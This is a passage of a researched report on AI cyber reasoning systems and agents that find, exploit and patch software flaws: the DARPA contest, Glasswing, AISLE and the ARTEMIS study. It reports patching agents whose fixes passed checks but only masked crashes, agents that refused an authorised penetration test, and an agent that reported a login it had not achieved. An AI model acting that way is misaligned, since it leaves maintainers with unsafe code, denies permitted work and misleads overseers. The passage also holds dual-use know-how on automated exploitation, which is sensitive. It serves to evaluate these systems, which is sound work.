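The contestants were cyber reasoning systems, which automatically find software flaws, prove that they exist and patch them. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, for which each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest, describes its 53 projects, which were based on open-source software such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Five didn't count towards the score because the organisers supplied no harness, a small program that feeds inputs to part of the software. For 16 of the other 48, the systems had 12 hours to search the whole codebase, and for the remaining 32 they had six hours to examine a recent change. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that models couldn't have memorised them.

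A system could earn points in four ways:

- a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave (up to 2 points)
- a patch that removes the flaw without breaking the program (up to 6 points)
- a correct verdict on whether a report from an automatic code checker describes a real flaw (up to 1 point)
- a bundle that links the proof, patch and report for the same flaw (up to 7 points, but negative if any link is wrong)

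The first three lost value over time:

points = full value × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × time allowed))

The organisers then multiplied each project's score by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of submissions that were correct. This multiplier barely affects a system that is right 90% of the time, but it removes 6% of the points at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%.

A team that immediately submitted a proof and a patch, correctly linked, earned 12 points: 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the link. The proof alone earned 2, so the contest mainly rewarded repairing software. The contest is still relevant to attacks because an attacker also has to find the flaw first. But a proof only has to trigger a fault, and the agents in *ExploitGym*, which started with such an input, mostly failed to turn it into a working attack.

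### How models and fuzzers work together

A modern fuzzer records which parts of a program each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and makes random changes to them. This is fast and doesn't require understanding the program, but the fuzzer can get stuck at a check that random changes almost never pass. One planted flaw, for example, could be reached only through a PDF file containing a particular kind of form.

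The first way to use a model is to help the fuzzer past such obstacles. The model reads the harness, works out what kind of input it takes and writes good starting inputs, called seeds. If the fuzzer later stops making progress, the model can study the code that blocks it and write an input that gets past that code. Models usually wrote a short Python script to produce the input, which is easier than writing a complicated file directly. Some teams also had models write rules for a file format, or programs that generate many valid variations.

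The second way is to let a model lead the search. The model reads the code, often along with results from conventional analysis programs, and lists suspicious places. After the list is filtered, an agent tries to build an input that triggers each suspected flaw. In some systems, one agent found an input that reached the suspicious code, and another changed that input until the program failed.

Five of the seven teams developed both approaches, while the other two relied on fuzzing for their proofs. The approaches can also be combined. When a model writes an input that reaches the right code but doesn't trigger the flaw, a fuzzer can try thousands of variations of it. The fuzzer can also give the model a record of which code its inputs have reached, along with inputs that came close. According to Zhang and colleagues, five systems passed their models' attempts to the fuzzers, and three passed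 information from the fuzzers back to the models.

With the work divided this way, the model only needs to be roughly right, because the fuzzer can make further attempts with little compute and a crash shows which one worked. Team Atlanta argue in their post about winning the final that combining many methods works only when there is a reliable way to judge the results. Agents that look for flaws in websites often have no such check.

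### Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck

The three highest-scoring systems combined models and tools in very different ways.

Atlantis, from Team Atlanta, used as many methods as possible. The team brought together researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities. Its technical report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), describes separate bug-finding systems for C and Java, and a third, called Multilang, that handled both. By design, the C system made extensive changes to the programs it tested and used models sparingly, while Multilang changed the programs less and used models much more. The systems shared little, so a fault in one was unlikely to stop the others. For patching, Atlantis had eight agents with different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks.

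Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, followed a fixed workflow. Its developers broke the job into small, well-defined steps and used a model only where conventional tools did not work well enough. They avoided expensive reasoning models because they thought mid-tier models would be sufficient for such narrow steps. Buttercup used models to write test cases for two standard fuzzers. Separate patching agents diagnosed each bug's cause, looked up code, wrote the fix and learned from failed attempts.

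RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, gave models the most freedom. It was built around a list of suspected bugs, which its agents investigated, tried to trigger and then patched. Theori (2025) describes it as the only finalist with a complete process for producing proofs without fuzzing, although it also ran fuzzers. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a flaw it had never triggered, and Team Atlanta credit it with three correct patches of this kind. Atlantis could have done the same, but its developers decided against the risk.

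### Scores and costs

The counts of accepted proofs and patches in this table come from Zhang and colleagues' submission records and include those for flaws the organisers hadn't planted.

| System | Score | Accepted proofs | Accepted patches | Correct submissions | Total spending | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 393 | 43 | 31 | 91% | $103,300 | $263 |
| Buttercup | 219 | 28 | 19 | 89% | $39,600 | $181 |
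| RoboDuck | 211 | 34 | 20 | 44% | $31,800 | $151 |
| FuzzingBrain | 154 | 28 | 14 | 54% | $75,400 | $490 |
| Artiphishell | 136 | 28 | 11 | 95% | $57,800 | $425 |
| BugBuster | 105 | 41 | 3 | 89% | $39,800 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | 10 | 1 | 1 | 43% | $7,800 | about $810 |

Atlantis won $4 million, Buttercup $3 million and RoboDuck $1.5 million.

BugBuster had nearly as many accepted proofs as Atlantis but spent only $1,100 on models, compared with Atlantis's $29,400. Its developers relied on conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used models mostly for supporting jobs such as writing seed inputs. It finished sixth because a bug in its patch submission system made it lose most of the points for patches.

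The model-led systems did better on Java. RoboDuck earned the most points for Java proofs (31.6), followed by FuzzingBrain (29.7), which also relied heavily on models. Atlantis earned 27.0 and BugBuster 21.1. On C, however, Atlantis and BugBuster earned about twice as many points for proofs as RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain. The Java comparison is fairer because the organisers released nearly all the Java tasks early, when most systems were still running. Even so, Atlantis failed to work on any tasks from one Java project.

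Spending more on models didn't reliably produce more proofs, though the two highest-scoring teams spent the most on them. Trail of Bits (2025) emphasises Buttercup's low cost per point. Buttercup processed about three times as many input tokens as Atlantis (12.8 billion compared with 4.1 billion), but it used cheaper models and so cost less. Its costs were also low partly because it stopped working long before the end.

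The average cost of success is less clear. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts it at about $152 per task. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award-ceremony slides by contest manager Carney, defines this as the cost per successful submission of any kind and puts total spending at $359,000. That would mean about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' records imply only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates. The $152 figure therefore seems to count duplicates. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, total spending averages about $830 per correct submission, or about $3,600 per accepted patch. These figures exclude development, for which each finalist received $2 million.

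### Different counts of the same flaws

Published accounts of the final give different success rates because the organisers corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The numbers found (54) and patched (43) did not change.

| | Of 70 (original count) | Of 63 (corrected count) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one system | 77% | 86% |
| Patched by at least one system | 61% | 68% |

The teams patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found, or about 80%. DARPA's announcement gives this figure as 68% in one place, but 68% is the share of all planted flaws that the teams patched.

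Kim, Han and colleagues credit Atlantis alone with finding 43 of the 70 planted flaws, or 61%. That 43 is Atlantis's number of accepted proofs and is unrelated to the 43 flaws that all the teams together patched. It also appears to include some real flaws, which shouldn't count towards a share of the planted ones. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, the FuzzingBrain team's paper, says that six of the team's 28 flaws were previously unknown.

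The count of real flaws also differs between sources. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, with patches for 12. They had access to the full contest database, while DARPA published its count before disclosure to the software's maintainers was complete. Further analysis probably explains the increase, though this explanation appears in neither source.

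Most of the real flaws were probably of limited use to an attacker. Of the 15 Java flaws, 14 made a program run out of memory or overflow its call stack. Such flaws can crash a service but usually don't let anyone take it over. The C flaws included two memory overflows that could be more serious.

### What the systems added to a plain fuzzer

To find out how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on them after the contest. They did three runs of up to six hours each, using 16 processor cores for each harness that could reach a flaw. Across the three runs, the fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 in total.

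The seven systems found 22 flaws that these fuzzers missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Since the systems found 54 in total, they must also have found 32 of the 34 that the fuzzers found. That leaves two flaws that only the fuzzers found and seven that neither the systems nor the fuzzers found.

Models were probably the main reason teams found the 22 flaws. Every system included parallel fuzzing and only a few teams added advanced fuzzing methods, but most teams found flaws that the plain fuzzers missed. The clearest evidence is FuzzingBrain, which found several of the 22 even though it added almost nothing to parallel fuzzing except models that looked for flaws and wrote inputs.

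The examples also fit this explanation. Some flaws required an input in a complicated format, while others required compressed data, an encoded web address or input that met a mathematical condition. A model can often read the code, work out what input it needs and write a script to produce that input.

Knowing roughly where to look also helped the systems. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that showed them a recent change to the code, a hint that a plain fuzzer can't use. Information about the flaw similarly made a large difference in *Patch-to-PoC* and the simulated networks.

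The comparison favored the fuzzers in other ways too. They had three chances, and they ran only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while the contestants had to divide their resources among as many as 55 harnesses for one program. A plain fuzzer would probably have found fewer than 34 flaws in the real contest.

The systems often failed for mundane reasons, most of which better models wouldn't have fixed. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up more than 20 gigabytes, so some systems ran out of disk space or memory. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once threw away valid proofs. Another project had five flaws that differed only in their line numbers, and several systems wrongly treated them as duplicates.

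A few flaws were hard for better reasons. Two required the system to do encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong. Giving the model a program to do the calculation would probably help. In another case, an easy flaw kept freezing the program being tested, which stopped the fuzzers from reaching other flaws behind it.

### Patches that pass the checks

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simple patching agents a working proof for each planted flaw. The agents were MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, a general coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had three runs. Claude Code patched 33 of the 63 flaws, MultiRetrieval patched 31, and together they patched 36. The models cost about $340 in total.

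The seven contest systems together patched 43 flaws, including 16 that neither simple agent could fix, but failed on nine that at least one of the agents could. The two agents together patched 36, fairly close to the contest systems' total. The contest systems had a harder job, though, because they usually had to find each flaw before patching it, while the agents already had the proofs.

Both simple agents also produced many patches that passed every automatic check but were wrong. Two reviewers read each patch that had compiled, stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how many times a faulty loop could run. Others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but left another open. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but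 miscoloured pixels at the edges of pictures.

A proof is much easier to check than a patch, because running the input shows whether the program fails, whereas a patch can stop one attack and still be inadequate. The organisers made their checks stricter by testing each patch against proofs from every team. By that standard, 84% of Atlantis's patches and 79% of Buttercup's were correct, compared with 32% for RoboDuck and 23% for FuzzingBrain. All 11 of Artiphishell's patches were correct, possibly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, though it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

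Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tended to test patches against several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a model review failures. They attribute most of RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's wrong patches to bursts of bad submissions on one or two projects. The number of patching agents doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. Buttercup and RoboDuck both divided patching among several agents, yet one was more than twice as accurate as the other.

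Newer models still have trouble writing correct patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated vulnerabilities in 2026. Both models had a low rate of fixing vulnerabilities completely without also changing how the software behaved. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, but the errors were much like those in the contest. An incomplete patch could help an attacker by leaving a usable flaw in software that its owner believes is safe.

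### Why reliability decided the ranking

The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Buttercup and RoboDuck did well at first, but Buttercup showed no activity after the third phase and RoboDuck none after the fourth. Atlantis scored in all seven. It was leading by late in the second phase but gained most of its final margin after that.

Many of the later flaws were easy to find. The organisers had designed most of those in Wireshark, for example, to test patching and the handling of duplicates, and a plain fuzzer could find them. A system that was still running could therefore score points without advanced methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied simple techniques would have finished in the top three. That seems plausible, but nobody entered such a system, and they ran the simple techniques under ideal conditions.

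RoboDuck lost second place to Buttercup because of its wrong submissions. Before penalties, RoboDuck had 227 points and Buttercup had 220. The penalties took 16 points from RoboDuck, which left it 9 points behind and reduced its team's prize by $1.5 million.

Elaborate designs had more ways to fail. Artiphishell combined 53 components and used the widest range of techniques, but it missed flaws that a plain fuzzer could find, partly because of a configuration problem. Atlantis was also complicated, and its independent parts didn't protect it from every mistake. Hours before the submission deadline, its developers found that a rule for skipping test code would have stopped it from patching any project with "fuzz" in its path. The organisers had been adding "ossfuzz" to project names, though none of the names in the final turned out to contain it.

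The systematic study has a possible conflict of interest. Several of its authors, including Zhang, were members of Team Atlanta, and others work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest. The fuzzer and MultiRetrieval in the follow-up tests also came from Atlantis. However, the scores come from the organisers, and the teams reviewed the parts of the study about their own systems. The main conclusion also isn't especially flattering to the winners, since it attributes much of their margin to rivals' breakdowns.

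### Why a contest can't isolate one component

The contest avoided several problems with the earlier comparisons. Each system had developers who wanted it to win, so none was a neglected rival left on default settings. The planted flaws were new, and no one could adjust a system after seeing the final tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that models and conventional tools can work together on large, real programs for days without supervision, and that such systems can still fail in ordinary ways.

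The competition's results are poor evidence about any single part of a system. Atlantis and RoboDuck had different models, fuzzers, agents and rules for submitting answers. They also spent different amounts, and one of them stopped early, so their scores don't isolate the effect of any one difference. Teams also chose which records to upload, so it is often impossible to work out why a system found or missed a particular flaw.

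In Atlantis's surviving logs, 118 proofs passed the contest's automatic check. Multilang produced 71% of them, the C system 15% and the Java system 13%. These shares can understate how much Atlantis needed the C and Java systems.

But the C system also submitted 68 duplicates, while Multilang submitted only one on the C tasks. The C system may often have found the same flaws a little later. If so, Atlantis could have lost much less than 71% of its proofs without Multilang. Multilang also had a larger model budget, on average, than either specialised system. Several of the 118 proofs could concern the same flaw.

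A better experiment would be to run Atlantis on the same tasks with and without Multilang, giving Multilang's share of the budget to the remaining systems when it is absent. Another would be to combine Atlantis's fuzzers with Buttercup's patching agents. Both experiments were hard to run after the contest because each team had built its system as a single unit for a cloud environment that no longer existed.

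### After the contest

All seven teams released their systems as open-source software, but running them took more than downloading the code. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 cloud machines. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that makes such systems easier to run and combine. The framework gives each system a fixed share of processors, memory and model spending, and lets systems exchange seeds, proofs and patches through shared files. Many of the framework's developers also belonged to Team Atlanta.

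Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis's three bug-finding systems to run on one machine. Each system took between one and a little over four days of work to adapt. They left out a complex method that works out inputs by solving equations about the program, because it caused compatibility problems on many projects. It had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest, so they expected to lose little without it. They ran the adapted systems on eight open-source projects, with 24 hours and a $50 model budget for each project, and found ten new bugs, three of them serious. When they published their results, maintainers had fixed three of the ten bugs, confirmed another, and not yet responded about the other six.

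This suggests that much of Atlantis's bug-finding ability didn't depend on its enormous contest budget. But no plain fuzzer ran alongside it for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the ten bugs required a model. Chin and colleagues have also shown that different systems can exchange findings, but they haven't yet measured whether a combination finds more bugs than a single system does.

DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Cybersecurity Dive, by the time the programme ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database programs SQLite and Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000.

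The 83 vulnerabilities are better evidence of practical value than the planted flaws, but they can't be used to score the contest systems, because the teams chose their own targets and had changed their systems by then. The teams also had to write human-readable reports and handle software that wasn't neatly structured like a contest task. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for the software inside medical devices, because the original source code for that software is often unavailable.

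Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori now sells its system as Xint, but one of its researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that fewer than five such organisations had signed agreements with the company. Some of those that hadn't signed thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others were interested but couldn't get permission.

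## Bugs found in real software and live networks

AI agents have found thousands of flaws in everyday software, including some that human reviewers and fuzzers had missed for decades. With permission, they have also broken into machines on a university network and into a government cloud system. These results show that the agents' skills carry over from tests to real targets. They are much weaker evidence on whether teams help, because companies usually report what a finished system found without running a simpler agent on the same software. How a system checks its findings seems to matter at least as much as how many agents it has.

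### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple scaffold, the same one that Anthropic had used with earlier models:

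1. Claude rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug.
2. The scaffold starts separate copies of Claude Code, each focused on a different file, and begins with the highest-rated files. The agents have no internet access.
3. Each agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test its guesses. It then either reports a bug with a demonstration or concludes that there isn't one.
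4. Another Mythos Preview agent reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

No planner directs the agents while they work. The design is essentially one agent making many attempts, with a rule that spreads the attempts across the code and a check at the end.

About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found multiple flaws, including one that was 16 years old. This flaw appears only when a single video frame contains tens of thousands of separate sections, which helps explain why years of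 fuzzing had missed it.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes, nearly all of them minor. Mythos Preview caused 595 minor crashes and took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

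### AISLE, Big Sleep and XBOW

AISLE, a security startup, has an unusually strong public record of finding flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company's account that its system found all twelve flaws OpenSSL announced in January 2026, and 13 of the 14 that received 2025 identifiers in the CVE list, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of the January flaws to both AISLE's researchers and someone from another organisation. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, gives the company's total for OpenSSL as 20 by April.

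AISLE's system scores potential flaws by priority and filters out likely false alarms, as TechRadar's *This might be one job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* explains. AISLE says its AI discovered the twelve January flaws and its research team validated them. The count of accepted flaws doesn't show how many candidates the team had to reject, or how long that took.

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory flaw in the database program SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. The agent started from recent changes to the code, the same kind of hint that helped the systems in the DARPA contest. In 2025, XBOW's agent reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws to companies, often for a reward. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the ranking partly reflects their judgement.

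### From candidate to confirmed flaw

A bug reported by an agent is unconfirmed until someone reproduces it. Memory errors are the easiest to check, because a standard tool can detect when a program misuses memory. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. A suspected flaw in a program's permissions is harder to confirm, because whoever checks it has to know what the developers meant to allow.

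Some companies have a separate agent check the findings. Summarised Essays' *Project Glasswing* (2026) outlines the system that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built around Mythos Preview. One stage maps the code and divides it among sub-agents. About 50 agents then search in parallel, each looking for one class of attack in one area, and run their own demonstrations. An independent agent rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding, but it can't add new ones. The last stage merges duplicates and writes the reports.

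Cloudflare found that many narrow searches worked better than one agent searching exhaustively. This fits the idea that teams help by searching more widely, though a single agent doing the same narrow tasks one after another might find just as much.

Parallel searches also produce more results to check later. Tenable ran Claude Mythos Preview twice on the same target with the same prompt and got different numbers of issues and different severity ratings, according to its *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*. Another run can therefore find something new, but it will also repeat old findings and add false alarms.

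Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for each stage of its own process. These are the totals for 2 November 2026, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
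| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, especially as Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The rate also excludes the 63% of reports that maintainers received without the firms' review. The firms count a bug as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

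Human checking is the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Adding more search agents to a process like this would mostly increase the number of candidates waiting for review.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

The security company VulnCheck has been much less impressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down VulnCheck's count of the 7,349 entries:

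| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic's figure of 629 patches is almost three times the 217 flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a comparison by a German AI news site, the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is probably the better measure of how many flaws are gone, but it is only 12% of the reports.

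Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck seems to have misread the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. More than a fifth of the ledger consisted of repeats that Anthropic's filtering had missed, and some had already gone to maintainers. In October, the company said it had sent out nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, but by November, after it had removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, the count was 3,225.

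Maintainers are fixing flaws faster than the ledger suggests, but still slowly. On 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of the figures posted by Openwall (2026). Since then, maintainers have patched about 100 a month. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, although some will not need a patch.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because a flaw that maintainers patch before attackers learn of it should never appear in a count of exploited flaws.

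Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The public figures leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners found and quietly fixed in their own products, so outsiders can't calculate how many flaws the programme has found in total or its overall error rate.

### What false reports cost maintainers

AI bug-finding has both helped and burdened curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In a post on its OpenSSL findings, AISLE noted that the curl project had cancelled its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, because of a flood of AI-generated spam. Around the same time, AISLE had reported five genuine flaws to the project.

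A bug report can take very little effort to produce but a long time to check. When Mythos Preview examined curl in May 2026, it returned five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's developers spent hours on them and concluded that one was real, with low severity. Later in the year, Anthropic sent curl 45 more reports. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of these by November. Of those 34, it had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine.

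Curl's maintainers confirmed about a quarter of the reports they had assessed, while Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94% of theirs. Part of the gap is probably due to different definitions, because a bug can be real without being a security risk. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so it has fewer real flaws left to find. But the gap also suggests that a high confirmation rate from reviewers hired by the finder can be a poor guide to how useful the reports will be to maintainers.

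Severity ratings have the same problem. Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. But in a VulnCheck analysis cited by KIberblick, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually know better which parts of a program an attacker could realistically reach.

The volume of reports burdens maintainers even when the reports are accurate. In an update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Since October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues.

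Anthropic has responded by letting maintainers choose to receive reports straight from the models, without human review, through the service described in its *OSS Scanner* (2026). Anthropic says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service clears Anthropic's bottleneck by passing the checking on to maintainers, so it makes sense only for projects with time to spare.

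### Model or pipeline

Anthropic's simple scaffold suggests that its results came mostly from the model, but AISLE disagrees. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model identified the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

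The obvious objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part by finding the right piece of code. It also gave hints: a reader in a forum thread started by evelinag (2026) quoted AISLE's own statement that some prompts suggested thinking about "wraparound behavior", where a number grows too large and starts again from the bottom. The OpenBSD flaw depends on this behavior. AISLE replies that a good scaffold would supply this kind of context anyway.

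False alarms are a more serious problem. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that the models in one of AISLE's tests flagged the flaw in 18 of 18 cases but raised a false alarm in 12 of 18. Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw, and a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the safe ones. It would produce 666 false findings for each real one. An automatic check that rejected 99% of the false findings would leave about seven for each real one, which a person could sort through. The real rate of false alarms on ordinary code may be much lower than two-thirds, but the example shows why a weak model needs an effective way to filter out false findings.

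AISLE then ran a fairer test, described in *System Over Model*, using a simple program called nano-analyzer that runs small models across a whole codebase instead of on selected extracts. The program repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw, and FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed new bugs that it found. The repeated detections largely resolve the complaint about selected extracts for that flaw. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that AISLE doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again this way. AISLE also asked the small models only to reason about exploits, and it accepts that building working ones might require a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

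*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw.

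The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, the number of serious published vulnerabilities across 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits, so organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

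In the crash test by Carlini and colleagues, each model had the same number of runs, and Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. This only partly answers how much more the newer model would find on a fixed budget, because the runs may not have cost the same and many crashes have no security value.

Epoch AI also takes Mythos Preview's single finding in curl as a sign that earlier tools had already found nearly everything the model could find. But in June, AISLE announced six new flaws in curl, including the oldest reported in the project, so one search with a strong model had apparently missed problems that another company's system could detect.

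On balance, a good pipeline seems able to make up for a weaker model in finding flaws, but much less so in exploiting them. A direct test would run a weaker and a stronger model in both a simple and an elaborate pipeline, with the same budget on the same code, and have experts check every report, including the rejected ones. Neither Anthropic's nor AISLE's results come from such a test.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

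The best field comparison of agent designs is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In it, ten professionals and several agents tested the same target, a live university computer science network with about 8,000 machines. Each participant had an ordinary student account and up to ten hours of active work.

The researchers also built their own team of agents, ARTEMIS. A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and starts as many sub-agents as it needs. Each sub-agent gets instructions written for its task. A triage module tries to reproduce findings before they are submitted. To run for hours, the system summarises its progress, clears its context and continues from the summary. One version used GPT-5 for everything, while the other used several models in turn as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

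Points depended on how serious each flaw was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

| Participant | Valid findings | Submitted findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 11 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 7 | 23.6 |
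| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 19.4 |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would rank third by number of valid findings. The professionals found very different flaws. Together they found 49 distinct ones, but none of them found more than 13.

This is one of the few field studies with any evidence about structure, because it ran GPT-5 in three different scaffolds. ARTEMIS produced six valid findings, compared with four each for the single agents Codex and CyAgent, and its findings scored more points. But each system ran only once, and ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours, while Codex stopped in less than 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. An evaluator could have restarted Codex about 30 times in ten hours. The result shows the value of a scaffold that keeps working, but not necessarily the value of a team.

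With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, only slightly more than CyAgent's 45.9%. Lin and colleagues say they expected this, because ARTEMIS adds organisation rather than knowledge, and a task on a single machine needs little organisation. However, teams also had no clear advantage on the simulated networks, which were large targets.

The researchers attribute the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to Sonnet 4's greater security knowledge, but this is doubtful. Sonnet 4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5 when both ran in CyAgent, and the better version of ARTEMIS also had a mix of supervisors. Luck could also explain much of the difference.

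Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and the penetration-testing team MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS accepted it using the same models. Incalmo, a toolkit that had done well on its developers' simulated networks, stalled during early reconnaissance. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid sequence of tasks. High-level tools can evidently fail on networks their developers didn't anticipate.

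ARTEMIS had some advantages over people. It could send a sub-agent after each lead while it continued scanning, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. It also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page. But it struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a critical flaw that 80% of the professionals found using one. It also reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Five of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions were invalid despite the triage module.

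When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could carry out the attacks but hadn't recognised the opportunities. Agents on simulated networks had the same weakness.

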